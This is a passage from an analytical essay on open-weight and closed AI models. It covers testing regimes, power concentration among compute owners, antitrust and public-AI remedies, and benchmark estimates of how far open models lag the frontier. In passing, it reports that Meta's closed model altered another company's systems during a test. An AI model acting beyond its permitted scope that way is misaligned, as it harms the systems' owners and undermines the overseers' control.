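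Testing has much wider support, but its supporters disagree about what should happen when a model fails. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, whose voluntary reviews could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation, but the evaluators could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. If they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

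The Trump administration's voluntary framework exempts American open models. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that under the version officials discussed with companies in August, only American developers of closed models with leading hacking abilities would submit them for testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a "terrible idea" but thinks the exemption is a mistake. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 soon after its closed predecessor altered another company's systems during a test. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from testing the new model.

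Opponents reply that testing an open model is of little use. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that users will create thousands of variants, so a federal test could be out of date within days and still give people false confidence. Testers can partly address this by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they cannot anticipate every later improvement or tool.

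Testing open models this way could amount to banning the most capable ones. Testers would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's guardrails, but they could give a closed model credit for its filters and monitoring. An open model could therefore fail when an equally capable closed model passed. If the government could block models that failed, the most capable models might be legal only in closed form, even though the law applied the same standard to open and closed models. Whether that happened would depend on how well developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

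A government that blocked an open model would also have to enforce the decision. MacCarthy thinks this is feasible because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He accepts that services abroad are a harder problem and wants China's cooperation.

A lab can keep its own model closed without any law, for safety, profit or both, and still oppose rules that would stop other companies from publishing theirs. But its decision does not bind other labs, so it has limited effect if a rival publishes a similar model a few months later. This is why those most worried about misuse want common rules.

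### What regulating a few firms assumes about governments

Someone who favours restriction can accept that keeping the best models closed leaves more power with the few labs that can train them, but argue that releasing them is more dangerous. A government can fine a company, change the rules it operates under or break it up years later, but it cannot recall published weights or undo a pandemic. It can also supervise five labs more easily than millions of people with their own copies. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the labs now largely set their own.

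This reply assumes that governments understand the technology well enough to regulate it, but Seger and colleagues say they still have to build that capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint attaches evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Governments would also have to regulate developers abroad, since strict rules for American labs would do little about an equally capable model that a Chinese company published.

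Finally, the reply assumes that governments will use their power over the labs for safety. After the June order against Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the US government had used its power that way. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease them as well as to reduce risk. Commey lists political capture among the possible lasting harms of controlled access, but sets all such harms to zero in the baseline calculation. If a government used its control of the leading labs to stay in office unlawfully, the resulting concentration of power might be as hard to reverse as a release of weights.

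Legal safeguards could reduce that danger. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In American law, those protections usually require a prompt decision and quick access to a court, neither of which Anthropic's customers had in June.

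## The case that open weights leave power with the owners of compute

Some critics of open weights don't want to ban them, but argue that they leave most of the power with the owners of compute, because anyone can download a model but few can afford the hardware to train one or run it for millions of people. This argument is made both by academics and campaigners who have long opposed the large technology companies and by Amodei, who runs one of the companies they oppose.

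### What stays concentrated when a model is open

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the academic case in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on open models, but find that this does not by itself loosen a few companies' hold on the data, human labour, software frameworks and compute that AI systems also need. In an earlier version that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they wrote that AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

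An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of corporate power in AI, calls openness a useful tool but "not a panacea", because the compute and data needed to use large open models are still too scarce and expensive for most organisations. It also warns that large companies can use openness to make their expansion look public-spirited.

In an opinion piece for the news site ScheerPost, Scott (2026) applies the argument to the letter of July 2026. The signatories include Nvidia, which leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the market for cloud computing. Scott concedes that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence from closed services.

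Nvidia has a reason to support open models beyond selling more chips. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that the company benefits when many organisations train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. Lambert's *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) agrees about the motive and calls the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. If one executive's departure can set them back that much, American open models depend heavily on a sponsor with its own interests.

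Other open models depend on sponsors too. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025. One of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a model from the more fully open OLMo family had 29,000. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the gap is large. Meta could stop releasing models at any time.

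Tan and colleagues add that closed models have advantages in distribution and data. Google can put its model into Search and Microsoft can put one into Office, where people will use it without choosing a model. The developer of a closed model also sees what users ask and which answers work. When dozens of companies host an open model, each keeps its own records, and the developer may not learn from any of them.

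Atkinson (2025), who was an in-house lawyer at the institute that makes OLMo, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models should have to obey the same copyright, privacy and contract law as closed ones. He thinks the evidence contradicts advocates who justify special treatment by saying that open models break up an oligopoly. He would make an exception only for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

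His conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about oligopoly. If a developer trains on someone's private data, the harm to that person is the same whether or not the model increases competition. But applying the same standard to everyone can be harder on open developers, because a company can filter a closed model's output after a complaint, while the developer of an open model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

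### Amodei's argument about hardware

Amodei made his version of the argument on X on 15 August 2026, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. Baker had attacked Anthropic on a podcast for wanting to decide, together with the US government, who could use the most powerful AI (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

In the post, Amodei wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, for reasons unrelated to regulation. He attributed this to scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers use more compute and data. Open weights "help some", he wrote, but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift the concentration to "those with the most compute and chips". He thought these were roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware providers. According to Kahn, he also said that a concentrated industry was very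 different from one in which only one or a few companies survive.

*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports the argument in much the same terms. Amodei proposes regulation that restrains the frontier labs, deals with dangerous capabilities and leaves room for open weights. He compares good institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Sacks replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

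Amodei's argument suits Anthropic, which has more than a million H100-equivalents and no open models, but the AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion without that interest. The main disagreement is over who holds the power. Amodei points first to the labs, while Scott points to Nvidia and the cloud companies. Both have a case, since OpenAI and Anthropic decide how to use their chips but rent nearly all of them from companies that could raise the price or decline to renew.

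The word "shift" understates what open weights change, however, because a customer loses access to the model only if every host refuses them. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 70% of AI compute, but they compete with one another, and other organisations own the rest. Amodei's argument is stronger on how much work each organisation can do with the model.

### How many copies each organisation can run

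Suppose a lab with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, runs the same open-weight model as an organisation with 1,000. If each copy needs *k* H100-equivalents, the lab can run this many times as many copies:

(1,700,000 ÷ *k*) ÷ (1,000 ÷ *k*) = 1,700

If two parties run the same open model, the one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies, whatever the model's size. More efficient software doesn't change that ratio, because a technique that halves the chips needed per copy lets both parties run twice as many.

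The lab can't use all its chips to run copies. If it kept half for training and experiments, it could run 850 times as many copies as the smaller organisation. But in May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again during the year, which would raise the ratio from 1,700 to about 6,800 if the smaller organisation added none.

How much the extra copies are worth depends on how far the work can be divided. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* copies working at once, and the rest has to be done one step after another, the copies finish the job faster than a single copy by a factor of

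1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If we assume for illustration that each copy needs eight H100-equivalents, the organisation can run 125 copies and the lab 212,500.

| Share of the job that can be split | Speed-up with 125 copies | Speed-up with 212,500 copies | Lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | None |
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 1.15-fold |
| 99.9% | 111 | 995 | 9-fold |
| All | 125 | 212,500 | 1,700-fold |

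On a single project, then, the lab's advantage is often far smaller than 1,700-fold. Even if only one-twentieth of the work must be done in sequence, the lab needs 13% less time. But the lab needs only a small part of its compute for that project, and can start hundreds of others with the rest.

Much research can be split among many copies of a model because it consists of separate attempts, such as searching different programs for security flaws or trying many ways to train a model. The lab's advantage in this work could approach the full 1,700-fold, until the lab runs short of good ideas, data or laboratory equipment. AI research is the most serious case for anyone worried about concentrated power. If the lab's copies find a better training method, the lab can use it in its next model and keep the weights private, so the two organisations would no longer have the same model. But AI experiments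 also need chips, so the lab would have to run fewer copies to make room for them.

The lab could also use its compute to run its model longer on each question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute to answer a question can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. An earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb in the middle of that range, about five times. By that rule, 1,700 times as much compute per question is worth about 1,700^0.7, or roughly 180, times as much pre-training compute. This is an upper limit, because the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

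Ord expects longer thinking to help most with problems that take people a long time and with those whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Open weights therefore matter somewhat less, for good and ill, when users have to supply much of the compute themselves. The earlier version adds that this may leave more room for smaller firms, since more of the cost would come from serving each customer. An organisation with 1,000 chips can still use all of them on one hard question, but it can't do that for every question or every user.

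A clinic that wants one reliable assistant has little reason to care about the ratio. If a single copy can answer its staff's questions, the lab's other 212,499 copies don't make those answers any worse. The clinic's problem is the cost of the first copy, including the staff to maintain it. Tan and colleagues note that downloaded weights come without the guaranteed uptime, regular updates and connections to other software that hosted services include.

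### Why advocates don't ask for equal capacity

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded research commons "will not match the budgets" of the largest labs. He wants "a credible alternative", and thinks a shortage of money could lead its researchers to designs and safety techniques that the labs overlook. The aims of the July letter published by Microsoft, such as competition and customer control, could also be achieved while some users have far more compute than others.

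An organisation can be free of a gatekeeper without matching its computing capacity. In the letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the online education company DeepLearning.AI says the restrictions of June 2026 showed that the US government and Anthropic could control other people's access to AI. An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model on its own 1,000 chips can't be cut off in that way, however many chips OpenAI adds.

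This answer works well for one customer but less well for all of a lab's customers at once. If a lab that used 850,000 H100-equivalents to serve the public shut down overnight, hosts of open models would need a great deal of spare capacity to replace it. They would not have that capacity during a chip shortage, so most of the lab's customers would have to wait or pay more.

A credible alternative also does little to help where power comes from doing more work than everyone else, as in AI research or a large cyberattack. People who worry about those cases want remedies that address the compute itself.

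### Antitrust action against exclusive cloud and chip deals

The AI Now Institute's essay calls for much stronger antitrust enforcement. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's main report that year, does too, according to a summary by Digital Government Hub. A competition authority could strike out contract terms that stop a lab from renting compute elsewhere or a supplier from selling to the lab's rivals. It could also prevent a cloud company from buying control of a lab.

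In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to compute.

This remedy's main weakness is that exclusive terms explain little of today's concentration. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft but now rents from several companies, as Anthropic does. Removing exclusivity clauses would free few chips, because a lab can still take capacity off the market by outbidding others. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that outbidding rivals for supplies is illegal monopolisation only if the buyer ends up selling its own products below cost and is likely to recover the loss later. That would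 be hard to prove against a lab that earns several times what its chips cost.

Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025. A lab that quadruples its compute every year would have about a thousand times as much by the end of a five-year case.

### A duty on cloud companies to serve all customers

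Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve the public on equal terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose similar rules for AI. Under these rules, a cloud company would have to rent chips to any lawful customer at published prices and could not favour its own models or the labs it invests in. Google, for example, could not turn away a company for hosting a cheap open rival to Gemini.

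Equal terms would protect open-model hosts from being refused, but not from being outbid. They don't increase the supply of chips, and if everyone pays the same price, the labs that earn the most from each chip will still rent the most. To change that, a regulator would have to reserve some capacity for other users.

The hyperscalers owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so reserving 5% of their compute would give 700 organisations 1,000 each. Together, those organisations would still have less than half the compute OpenAI used. The regulator would also become a gatekeeper, because it would have to decide which organisations qualified.

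### Publicly owned AI infrastructure

Tan and colleagues propose "public AI", meaning publicly funded infrastructure and institutions that run open models as well as build them. They compare open weights to books in a free library so large that readers need a paid guide to find anything, with compute and technical support as the guide. The books belong to everyone, but only those who can pay for the guide will benefit.

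Their proposal has four principles. Public money should pay for running and improving models, not just for pre-training. Everyone should be able to use and adapt competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits, should host them. Governments should encourage or require private companies to commit to openness, safety and community control. The AI Now Institute's essay proposes conditions on public funding, such as open licences, so that the money does not simply enrich large private labs.

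Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential but argue that it does little to give anyone access to AI. Rules like those Amodei favours could restrain a frontier lab without giving universities any chips.

Public AI that serves many users with modest needs would be affordable, but matching the labs would be very expensive. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 gigawatts, so 1,000 would need about 1.1 megawatts. At Patel's base cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, those 1,000 would cost $11 million to $17 million a year. Matching OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would cost $19 billion to $29 billion a year, and OpenAI has kept growing since.

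The main objection Tan and colleagues consider is that public projects are often inefficient and vulnerable to capture by private or political interests. They answer that governments also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that a joint project of many countries could resist capture, as the physics laboratory CERN has. But none of those projects had to keep up with private rivals spending tens of billions of dollars a year. AI chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a government that takes five years to approve and build a data centre could end up with chips that deliver little more than a quarter of the computing per dollar of new ones.

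Public funding can also benefit the companies it is meant to counterbalance. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta and other corporate developers of open models would gain if taxpayers made those models cheaper to run. A government that controls the only public cluster could also cut off users it dislikes, which is one reason to divide control among several institutions.

Who owns the hardware matters as much as who provides the service. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute argued in July 2026 that Europe's hopes for AI sovereignty cannot be separated from its existing dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. If a European public service rented its chips from those companies, a US government order could still shut it down.

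## Do open models stay close to the frontier with less compute?

The competition case depends on open models being nearly as good as the best closed ones, because a buyer who needs frontier-level work has no use for a cheap model that can't do it. The Chinese companies that build most of the best open models have far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet on most measures, open models have reached the level of the best public closed models within two to seven months. Whether they keep up depends on how good a model a lab can build with limited compute, and on whether the companies that build good models keep publishing the weights.

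### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even though few of them have taken all the same tests. An anonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

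1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which the frontier model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the frontier model in at least 5% of them.

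In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 5% rule favors open models. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap widely, so the models could count as equals under the 5% rule, but K2.6 is at least five months behind under the stricter rule.

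### Kimi K3 and the releases that followed

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, but uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of weights) for each token. Moonshot concedes in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index, behind the same two models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concluded that the gap to the frontier, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

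The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used. From early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI of about 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The same method gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, where agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is good at, make up 58% of the weight. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

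K3 was also much more expensive than earlier open models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.32 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Buyers could not get near-frontier performance and a very low price in the same open model.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It uses the same base model as K3 but went through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 44 for K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. But after a round of closed releases in November, including Claude Fable 5.2, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind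 the best closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights.

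| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These five releases show no clear trend. They also understate the usual gap, because a model's lag is smallest on the day of its release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. Nobody published a better open model in the next 29 days, so the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Epoch's daily average avoids this problem.

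The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model at hacking is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which is six to seven months behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster than they used to. They divide language models into three eras (early chatbots, reasoning models and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each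 era.

Three eras are very few for a trend, and an open model that matches the first model of an era may still be well behind the current frontier. Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. Still, the comparison across eras is good evidence that a closed lab now has less time to sell a new kind of capability before an open model offers something similar.

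### Why the true gap is probably larger

Developers know what kinds of task a public benchmark contains, so they can create thousands of similar tasks to train their models on. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which developers can't train for, and suspects that developers of open models train harder for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose.

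The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was also uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists independent results in which scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, but only from 47% to 52% on a broad exam of expert knowledge and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. Extra reinforcement learning on agent tasks would produce this pattern, whether it made the model better at the work itself or mainly at the tests.

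Some of the improvement seems to be real. On an evaluation of professional work, K3.1 Pro was only 20 Elo points behind Opus 5.5, which means judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 53% of the time. In scientific computing, though, K3.1 Pro scored 38% in Moonshot's own comparison, while Opus 5.5 scored 63% and GPT-6 Astra 68%.

Published results can also mislead because developers leave some tests out. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, but scaling01 found none for long documents or serious mathematics. At least one other leading open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, appears to be weak on long documents. Mozilla reports that it scored 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

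The safeguards on closed models can lower their scores too. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. But Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. The comparison is fair for customers, who would run into the same fallbacks, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic can build.

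These comparisons also leave out models that the labs haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April for selected organisations only. Anthropic published a score for the model on its own version of the ECI, which scaling01 converts to about 161 on Epoch's scale. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.1, scored 149.9, and GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best public models, scored 157.7. Including Mythos Preview widens the April gap between open and closed models from about 8 points to about 11.

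In the summer, scaling01 estimated that Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview 7 to 12 months after its announcement. K3.1 Pro probably did so at the early end of that range. Its weights came out 7 months after the announcement, and on Raschka's index it beat Fable 5, whose ECI was about the same as Mythos Preview's.

The gap between open models and the best released models matters more for prices, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. But the gap between open models and a lab's unreleased models also matters for the lab's power, because the lab can use its best model for its own work before anyone else has it.

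### How much a lab with a tenth of the compute can catch up

Training compute alone does not explain how models rank. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with roughly 11 times as much compute, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with roughly 86 times as much. Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but only very large errors would change the conclusion that Moonshot got more from each calculation.

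A gap in total compute budgets is harder to overcome, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. It considers three ways a lab with so much less compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and distilling their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

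Having less compute pushes researchers to be inventive. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company never had "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so focused on basic research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). A small lab can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it less.

However, a rich lab can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Google introduced it, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Epoch therefore thinks the richer labs are likely to invent new methods faster.

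Moonshot says that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did a year earlier. Its rivals also got more efficient during that year, so this large gain doesn't show that Moonshot is improving faster than they are.

Chinese labs have also had the advantage of fewer customers to serve, which let them use more of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as they gain customers. According to Interconnects, demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers.

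A lab that copies others doesn't have to find out for itself what works. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several labs had reasoning models within months, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

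But the copying lab still has to work out the details and do its own training run. If the run takes three months, the leader has had another three months to advance by the time it ends. Zhipu and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final training, so copying hasn't spared them that cost. Rich labs can also copy from poor ones, especially those that publish their work. Epoch doubts that copying makes up for anything like a tenfold difference in compute.

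### What distillation adds

In the strict form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *x* a probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it *q*(*x*), training adjusts the student's weights to make

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

as small as possible, which happens when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student learns which token the teacher thinks best and also how plausible it finds the others.

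This requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone can compute them from open weights, but the seller of a closed model can withhold them. A rival with only ordinary access to a closed model can send it many questions, collect the written answers, throw out the bad ones and fine-tune its own model on the rest. Epoch considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but most people use it. A rival can also ask the stronger model to grade answers from the rival's model.

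Both methods save compute because the compute-heavy trial and error already happened when the teacher model was trained. They also need surprisingly little data. According to Epoch, researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, though MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

DeepSeek's own experiment shows how much a student can learn. It fine-tuned several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Epoch's table gives the number of weights that each model uses per token:

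| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 uses about a fifth as many weights per token as R1 and keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70% on the harder AIME problems and on GPQA. The smallest version keeps less than half of R1's score on GPQA. Testing only on MATH would therefore make distillation look far more effective than it is. The 32-billion-parameter version did best, but it uses nearly as many weights per token as R1, so its results don't show much about how far distillation can shrink a model.

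There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was one of several techniques behind that result, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Epoch uses GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, as an example of distillation. People preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time in direct comparisons, but GPT-5-mini does clearly worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

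Distillation alone also typically isn't enough to make a model good at long tasks. The model has to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which takes compute and many practice tasks. Epoch's "weak" guess is that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

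Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to K3. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Interconnects thinks distillation played at most a relatively small part in K3, because the model is too good to be an imitation. According to scaling01, distillation must explain some of Chinese labs' recent progress, but nobody outside those labs can say how much.

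A rough calculation supports Epoch's guess. Suppose that the frontier labs' compute grows fourfold a year, and that better methods triple what each unit of compute can do, which is the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the cost of running models. The frontier's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows 12-fold a year. A lab whose effective compute is *R* times smaller is behind by

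12 × ln *R* ÷ ln 12 months

If a lab has a tenth of the frontier's compute and methods that are just as good, *R* is 10 and the lag is 11 months. Epoch's measured lags of four and six months correspond to an *R* of 2.3 and 3.5, so distillation and other shortcuts would have made up a factor of roughly three to four. If benchmarks understate the lag and it is really nine months, *R* is 6.4 and the shortcuts would have made up a factor of only about 1.6.

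### What would widen the gap

The simplest cause would be a bigger difference in compute. American labs will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. Export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Moonshot's disclosures about K3 point to weaker Nvidia chips made for export and to chips from another company it doesn't name, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware (2026). Tang Jie, whom Epoch identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

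Chinese labs can partly compensate by renting chips abroad or using smuggled ones, and in the longer run China may make enough of its own. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about after that.

AI that speeds up research would help the leading labs more than others if they have both the best models and the most chips to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch described these gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Smaller labs benefit too. Late in the development of Moonshot's K3, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. But every rival can use the models Moonshot publishes for its own research, while a closed lab can keep its best model to itself.

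Frontier labs could also make their models harder to copy. If they offer their best models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, rivals can't distil those models and may not find out what the models can do. But the lab loses revenue it needs for its next cluster. Blocking suspicious users would cost less, but it would slow open developers only if they rely on distillation, and they may not rely on it much if Interconnects is right about K3.

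### Who publishes weights, and why

The gap also depends on which models companies choose to publish. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. The larger gpt-oss model has an ECI of 140.8 and GPT-5 has 150.0, so OpenAI could have published the weights of a much better model.

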